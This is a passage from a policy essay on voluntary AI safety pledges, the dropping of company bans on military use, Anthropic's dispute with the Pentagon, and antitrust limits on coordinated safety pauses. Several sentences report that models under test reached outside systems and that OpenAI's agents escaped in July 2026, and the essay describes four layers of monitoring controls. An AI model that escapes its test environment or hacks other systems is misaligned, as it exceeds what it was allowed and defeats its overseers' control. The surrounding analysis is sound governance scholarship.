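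Labelling was partly new and scored well, which goes against the idea that companies only continued their existing practices. But six of the eight companies that made pictures or sound sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind the labelling standard, so they had a shared method to adopt that they had helped write.

xAI did not sign the 2023 pledges but published a model card for Grok-1 that November, so a company did not need to sign to adopt the practice. In 2025 xAI published model cards late, and so did Google, which had signed. Google's delay shows that signing did not guarantee timely publication, but two companies are too few to measure the effect of signing.

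The pledge probably helped critics more than it changed what companies did. Before July 2023, a critic of a company's testing could only call it inadequate. Afterwards, Stein-Perlman could go through a list of promises and ask about each one. Companies also used the text, as OpenAI did in its first frontier safety framework. An Amazon executive said the commitments had served as a foundation for work with governments around the world, which came to include the Seoul pledge.

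### The accord of September 2026

The second pledge followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models being tested had reached outside systems. Its signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. All of their companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed only the first pledge.

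The document goes by two names. Trump published it on Truth Social as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These may be the name of the announcement and the heading of the text. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order Trump signed the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use.

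Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack other systems.
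2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Listed companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way, with internal checks, outside auditors and an audit committee. But financial auditors have detailed accounting standards, and the accord included no equivalent. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but has no agreed basis for judging whether they are strict enough.

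The accord improves on the 2023 text by covering training, so it applies to dangers like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which happened before any public release. But it is weaker on disclosure. In 2023 companies promised to publish reports, whereas in Mascellino's account of the four layers the findings go to the board. If the findings stay there, outsiders will find it harder to notice a breach.

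The board committee's independence also depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so a committee could oppose him only as long as he tolerated it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and no one announced a way to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which is best placed to pursue a company over a false claim about its own promises.

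The people involved disagreed about the commitment's significance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start" and that Amodei also called it only a start. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

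Some of OpenAI's actions since then fit the accord, including the outside assessors and internal safety reviews it announced in November. The accord may have encouraged these steps, but OpenAI was also responding to the July attack, and it had argued for structured safety documentation the day before the signing. The assessors' limited access to staff and messages would make it hard for them to do the job the accord gives an outside auditor.

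### The chemical industry's experience

Chemical companies made a similar bargain in the 1980s. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in the industry fell sharply. The American manufacturers' association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes on health, safety and pollution that its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside audits, and the association did not penalise members that fell short.

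In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether pressure to conform, of the kind DiMaggio and Powell described, would improve members' conduct without penalties. American law required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the programme, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They found that companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join, and that after joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions.

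This is good evidence against assuming that a public commitment leads to improvement. It does not prove that the programme made pollution worse, since members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. A weak programme may even help its worst members by letting them share the reputation of the best.

The comparison fits the 2026 White House pledge better than the 2023 one. In 2023 the first signatories included the companies with the most developed safety practices, so they do not look like poor performers seeking cover. In 2026 half of the signatories had just reported that their models had broken into other people's systems, a situation closer to that of the chemical companies after Bhopal.

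King and Lenox also had a measure of harm that the law required every company to report. Nobody studying AI companies has such a measure, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what each company chose to publish.

The chemical association later became stricter. SupplyChainBrain reported that when the association introduced a product safety code, it said that compliance was mandatory and that independent auditors would regularly verify it. The 2026 accord includes outside auditors from the beginning, an advantage over early Responsible Care, but it has no penalty for a company that fails its audit or never hires an auditor.

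### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

The best argument for pledges is that they help governments write better laws later. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before regulators required them. A government that legislates early has to guess which rules will work, and a bad rule can be hard to remove. If companies try a practice voluntarily, legislators can see what it costs and whether it helps.

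A pledge might also matter in court without any new law. To win a negligence suit, someone harmed by a company must show that it failed to take reasonable care. Wildeford explains that courts often judge this partly by what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for a danger and one does not, the victim's lawyers can point to the others. A joint pledge makes this argument easier because it shows that the industry knew about the danger and thought the precaution sensible.

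Common practice can protect companies too. A developer that tests as little as its rivals will say that it met the industry's standard, but American courts do not have to accept this. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios then, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A plaintiff's lawyer can do little with a commitment to "work toward" something, which gives companies a reason to prefer such wording.

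Wildeford also takes the objections seriously. A company can withdraw from a pledge whenever it likes, and competition gives it a reason to. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, while AI models improve greatly within two or three years. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but a bad enough AI accident might leave no chance to learn. Wildeford concludes that pledges are a useful beginning and that governments will have to go further, probably soon. Chris Painter of METR similarly told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

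Critics fear that a pledge can also delay the law it is supposed to prepare for, by letting a government say that it has acted. The federal record partly supports them. In 2023 the Biden White House called its pledge a first step towards binding obligations, but three years later the Trump administration brokered another voluntary one. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis, had already described the June 2026 request for early access to models as a continuation of Biden's approach. The September accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but Trump opposes new rules. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the House's earlier proposals and called consensus "elusive". Congress might have failed to legislate even if there had been no pledges,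 so they may be more a result of the deadlock than a cause of it.

Lawsuits have already begun without either. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the July attack that relies on a California law against unauthorised computer access, which would apply even if OpenAI had never signed anything. The accord could still affect later cases. If companies set up the four layers, they will produce regular written reports on which safeguards failed and whether anyone fixed them. Plaintiffs can often obtain such documents, and a report of a known, unfixed fault would be strong evidence of carelessness. That should encourage companies to fix what their auditors find, though it may also lead them to put less in writing.

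## Company bans on military use, and how they were dropped

The 2023 White House pledge placed no limits on military use. Several companies that signed it had set their own limits unilaterally. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google dropped or loosened theirs, and Anthropic started offering its models more widely to defence agencies. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give up its last two limits, the US government tried to shut it out of federal business.

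### What the companies had ruled out

Google wrote its rules in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google promised not to pursue weapons, other technologies meant mainly to injure people, or surveillance that broke international norms. It still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

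OpenAI's usage policy went further and banned all "military and warfare" uses. Meta's policy for its Llama models banned military, warfare and espionage uses, but anyone could download the models, so Meta could not easily tell who complied. Anthropic restricted uses such as designing weapons, and in June 2024 it announced exceptions for some government agencies.

The companies' rules covered different things. Google could help the Pentagon defend its computers without breaking its promise, while OpenAI was unsure whether its policy allowed such work. The industry therefore never shared a single conspicuous limit, the kind Schelling thought easiest to keep.

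### How the limits changed

| Date | Company | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service "to harm yourself or others", for example by developing weapons | Clarity about permitted work, such as cybersecurity |
| November 2024 | Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of Llama | The same ban, with an exception for US agencies and their contractors | American security and the global AI race |
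| February 2025 | Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that breaks international norms | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in AI |
| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic | Various limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude | No lethal autonomous warfare and no mass surveillance of Americans | The Pentagon had demanded an end to all limits |

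OpenAI lifted the ban without announcing it, and the public learned of the change from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology then explained that OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording might have forbidden such projects. OpenAI deleted the whole category, though this reason would have justified only an exception for cybersecurity.

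Meta announced an exception to its ban. Deccan Herald reported that Meta was working with defence contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. According to Fortune (2024), Oracle was adapting Llama for the routine task of helping technicians find faults in aircraft, though Scale AI was preparing it to help plan operations. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued in a post quoted by Mobile World Live that such work would help establish American open-source standards in the global race for AI leadership. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama. Meta's ban had not stopped them, so until the exception it mainly restrained organisations that cared about Meta's terms, including American ones. Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objected that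 the new arrangement seemed to contradict Meta's own policy.

Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with general promises, quoted in Jersey Evening Post (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a blog post. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the post, which did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025).

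### Copying, or the same customer?

None of the companies credited a rival with the idea of dropping its ban, although companies often named the document they were following when they published system cards and frontier safety frameworks. A company can take some credit for copying a precaution but has no reason to mention copying the removal of one, so their silence is weak evidence against copying.

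The dates and stated reasons suggest a common cause. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes Meta and Anthropic opening their models to American defence agencies at about the same time, both through contractors that could handle the security and procurement requirements. Such partnerships take time to arrange, so neither company was likely just reacting to the other's announcement. Meta and Google both cited international competition, and all four companies were dealing with the same potential customer. This looks more like what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure than imitation.

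Imitation may still have helped end the bans. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that the companies had abandoned their refusals "one after the other". By the time Google changed its principles, three rivals were already seeking or doing work for the Pentagon, so Google could expect less disapproval than it would have met in 2018. Tegmark added that every company had done this, which is too sweeping for Anthropic. Rivals' behaviour also mattered most clearly in Anthropic's case.

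### Anthropic's refusal

This account comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to add Claude to a new platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services.

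The two remaining limits still let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, plan operations and carry out cyberattacks. According to PPC Land, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the company already supported 98 to 99 percent of potential applications. On 21 February Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's contract also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. If that was accurate, Anthropic had stopped insisting on the ban by 26 February, when Amodei defended only the two limits.

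Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved, mostly on technical grounds. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, so a limit to "lawful" uses did not satisfy him. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and Amodei argued that the law had not caught up.

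At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

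Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The opening was valuable because Claude had been the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI had negotiated. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that some OpenAI and Google employees filed in a personal capacity to support Anthropic's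 lawsuit.

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon had been worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the government's measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic, which had an incentive to stress the damage in court, though the government did not rebut the revenue estimate.

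Anthropic had already cut back its other limits on military use, but by the standard used for other stress tests, it kept the last two. It lost more by doing so than any company had lost by keeping the practices described so far.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his officials had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

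The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing permitted work. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. That finding does not fully answer the majority, who also worried about what Anthropic might build into a model beforehand. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and Lin saw no explanation of why those tests would miss such a change.

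The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's broader boycott, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

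Even Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's limits only indirectly. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. On her reading, the government may refuse to buy from a company because of its limits, but it may not try to ruin the company for defending them in public.

### Does defence work make AI safer?

Google and Anthropic argue that democracies need the best AI because their adversaries will use it too. Amodei also pointed to the partially autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses to defend itself, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous systems more reliable. The Pentagon did not accept. A company that refused all military work could not have made this offer, which is a reasonable argument against a total ban.

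The argument is weaker as a reason for accepting every lawful use. If the purpose is to protect democracies from authoritarian governments, the argument gives a company no reason to help a democracy conduct mass surveillance of its own citizens. Google's blog post does not resolve this, since a country can lead in AI with or without a rule against such surveillance.

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments should make military decisions because they answer for them, and that a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Such calls would work badly in a war, but that is an objection to the procedure for exceptions. The Pentagon could plan around a fixed limit that it knew in advance.

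Other critics think Anthropic's limits are too narrow. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports linked Claude to the strike. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that even using it in the strike would not have violated Anthropic's limits, because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the research for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, told Krishan that the limits are flawed because they depend on the type of use, so they could permit a use in which Claude's mistake contributed to a massacre.

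Nong is right about what the limits leave out. A weapon would not count as fully autonomous if a human approved its targets, but someone who approves hundreds of suggested targets in a day may add little protection. But a limit based on outcomes would be harder to apply, because nobody knows the outcome when signing the contract and Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. Anthropic's existing limits are also only contract terms that it cannot enforce by technical means, so it might never learn of a breach.

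### When the buyer punishes the company that complies

In the two-company example, the threat of a rival's response deters a company from breaking a norm. In this dispute, the largest buyer punished the company that kept its limits, and a rival gained the business. Patience does not help much here, because the company expects to keep losing as long as it refuses to drop its limits.

The buyer could also use each company's concession against the next. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never objected, so their policies could affect Anthropic even if it never read them. Copying can end a norm in this way even if no company sets out to imitate another, because the customer tells each company what the others have accepted, and the last one to refuse looks unreasonable.

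A joint pledge might have weakened that argument, since Hegseth could not have contrasted Anthropic with rivals that had promised the same thing. But governments have organised most of the industry's pledges, and the American government was unlikely to organise one that restricted its own purchases.

Publicity brought Anthropic allies, but Lin found that it also provoked the punishment. She thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have quietly made a deal afterwards. A large buyer may accept limits in a private contract that it would reject if the company announced them publicly. A company selling to such a buyer might therefore protect its limits best by keeping them private, but then its rivals could not learn of them and follow.

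## Competition law and the difference between copying and agreeing

Rivals that want to keep a costly limit could agree on it instead of watching what the others do. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) makes such an agreement risky. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly promised not to sell AI for mass surveillance, a prosecutor or a disappointed buyer could have accused them of an illegal boycott. Each company was free to refuse on its own, even if it did so because the others had refused.

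### What courts require beyond parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Each of these requires at least two parties, so a company cannot violate section 1 by acting alone.

The US Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954). A suburban cinema in Baltimore asked the major film distributors for new releases, and they all refused, preferring downtown cinemas. The distributors knew of one another's refusals, but each also had its own reason to refuse, since downtown cinemas drew larger audiences. The Court upheld a jury's verdict for the distributors and said that parallel behaviour does not by itself break the law.

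*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) extended this to the start of a lawsuit. Telephone subscribers alleged that regional companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive as saying that entering a neighbour's market might earn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Court dismissed the case because each company had good reasons of its own to stay in its territory. It held that plaintiffs must state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can demand a company's internal documents.

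Companies that conspire rarely put their agreement in writing, so courts also accept indirect evidence. They look for private contact between the companies shortly before the conduct in question, a motive to conspire, an abrupt change in behavior that outside events do not explain, and conduct that would have hurt each company if it had acted alone.

Treating conduct against a company's own interest as evidence of agreement is awkward for safety norms. In the two-company example, a month of testing benefits a company only if its rival tests too, so a company that keeps the norm is acting in a way that would hurt it if it acted alone. The more a company gives up to keep a norm, the more its conduct can look like evidence of a conspiracy. Courts reduce this problem by accepting that companies in a concentrated industry take account of one another, so they usually want some other sign of an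 understanding as well.

The understanding need not be explicit. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking each for the same restrictions on rival cinemas, and named all eight at the top of the letter. The distributors accepted the main demands. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each had joined the plan knowing that it depended on the others.

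European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. A single meeting where one company reveals its plans can be enough, because the EU's courts presume that the others will use what they heard. A company may still adapt to what it sees its rivals doing. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the EU's top court held that parallel prices prove collusion only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

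### Copying a card, sharing a warning, agreeing to wait

Copying a system card is safe under American and European competition law, because the first company publishes the card for everyone and a rival that imitates it has its own reasons, such as avoiding bad press. Even a formal agreement on the card's layout would carry little risk. American courts judge most agreements between rivals by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A shared layout has the benefit of helping customers compare products.

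Exchanging safety information is harder to classify, because the same conversation can include a warning and a business plan. If one company tells another how users bypassed its filters, both can fix their models. If it adds that the fix will delay its next release by six weeks, the rival learns that it can wait too. An article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, points out that the Justice Department treats some exchanges of information as violations in themselves. The article applies this to Project Glasswing, whose members share technical data and best practices, and warns that outsiders may suffer because members can secure their systems first. The concern about shared plans is reasonable, but the complaint about exclusion is weaker, since Anthropic chose who received Mythos Preview and a single seller can usually choose its customers.

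An agreement to slow down carries the most legal risk of the three. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if they sign a contract to pause together. The risk is in between if each signs a separate contract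 with the same auditor, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

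### What companies have built within these limits

The Frontier Model Forum keeps to subjects that are safer under competition law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit (such as ways round a model's safeguards), threats to the companies' systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members can warn one another about all three without discussing prices or release dates.

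Fear of competition law may have limited other cooperation. An earlier article by Felstead in Lawfare suggests this as one possible reason why OpenAI and Anthropic included only released models when they tested each other's models in 2025. Neither company gave that reason, and both also had trade secrets to protect. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing the same example, argues that the main harm from unclear law is the projects that companies never start. That is plausible but almost impossible to measure, since those projects leave no public record.

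By September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to CNN reporting summarised in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis proposed a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

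Congress gave the brokers' authority a legal role, and a federal agency supervises it, which gives its rules some protection from antitrust suits. A purely private AI body would lack that protection. It could recommend tests, but if its members agreed not to release models that failed, they would again be agreeing to limit output. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, including a duty to fix what the testers find. A binding rule of this kind would give a private body more influence over its members but also increase its legal risk.

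Companies can also use private safety standards against their competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit paid for about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The association rejected it by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers' campaign had no immunity from antitrust law. A standards body run by three leading AI companies would face a similar temptation to require tests that smaller developers could not afford.

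Elon Musk proposed a different arrangement, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would let rivals test their models before release. This would spread expertise, but it would also show each company what its competitors were about to launch.

### September 2026

Anthropic had publicly made a conditional offer before the autumn. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and called for government support for a global effort.

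In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Common safety standards and limits on speed would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and a third step would involve authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He did not think the government had to join the companies' discussions, but he wanted it to grant "a narrow waiver" so that they could legally discuss some safety matters.

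Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably that day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, noted that each company could slow down at any time, but that the industry's proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, regulation. Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and promised to follow it. He also welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work.

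Six days after the essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

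| Date in 2026 | Event | How the subscribers use it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Senior employees publish their joint statement | Coordination was taking shape |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay | An offer |
| 12 September | The other leaders respond | Acceptance |
| 12 September | Amodei writes that a waiver would be needed | The companies knew that this was coordination |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | They intended to go ahead anyway |
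| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | They had already begun |

The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial. As of the September reports, the case was newly filed and no judge had ruled on whether it could go forward.

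### Offers, signals or appeals to government

The subscribers' case resembles *Interstate Circuit*, in which someone proposed a plan to several rivals at once and each knew that the plan depended on the others. It differs from *Twombly* because it does not depend mainly on parallel conduct. The Sherman Act has no exception for agreements made in public.

The subscribers still have to show what the companies agreed to do. Altman's clearest promise was about admitting evaluators, which does not limit output. Amodei's summary of the plan named no speed, starting date or trigger for a slowdown. Anthropic had written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. By that standard, the leaders had agreed that slower would be better but had not agreed on a pause. The private work that Lehane confirmed could matter more. It would help the subscribers a great deal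 if it included discussion of release dates, but only a little if it was limited to the proposed standards body.

An offer to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon booklets for newspapers, told investors on a public call that the company would stop fighting for its main rival's customers if the rival showed similar restraint. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, under a law that does not require an agreement and that private plaintiffs cannot enforce. Valassis settled in 2006. Amodei can argue that his essay was different because it asked governments to act, whereas Valassis's investors did not need the details of its terms. American law protects even joint campaigns for laws that would restrict competition.

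As signals, such statements are weak. Take the two-company example again, with d at 0.8 and breaches that come to light after one period, and suppose that a company testing alone earns 4. If both companies test, each can expect 50 in total. If only one tests at first, it can expect 28 and its rival 38, because neither tests after that. If neither ever tests, each can expect 30. A company that puts the chance of its rival testing at p should therefore test if

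50p + 28(1 − p) ≥ 38p + 30(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 1/7, or about 14 percent. A statement that raised p from 10 to 20 percent would change what the company does, although nobody had promised anything. But a company that plans to skip the tests also gains if its rival believes the statement, since it then earns 38 instead of 30. Careful and careless companies both have a reason to say "we will if you will", so hearing it should not change p much.

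Rivals learn more from actions that require a company to give something up. They learned more from Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators and OpenAI's training pauses than from the September exchange, and neither the offer nor the pauses required an agreement.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption can argue that competition law protects customers from paying more or getting less, while a catastrophe would also hurt people who are not customers. Gan's model, in which one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, supports permitting some agreements. It also suggests an alternative in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, so that none can get ahead and all slow to the pace they would choose together. But real companies would publish late or hold something back, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

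Proposed antitrust exemptions differ greatly in what they would permit. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would cover only the sharing of information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. An argument for letting companies share warnings about attacks does not show that they should be allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI.

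The headline's "moat" is a barrier that protects established companies from newcomers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson expressed the same worry, as a personal opinion, in Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for many new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones stop competing. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

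*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether companies need an exemption or guidance. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One wanted binding regulation instead, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another suggested a standards body. A third feared that officials who weighed safety against competition would soon be asked to weigh other political goals too. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

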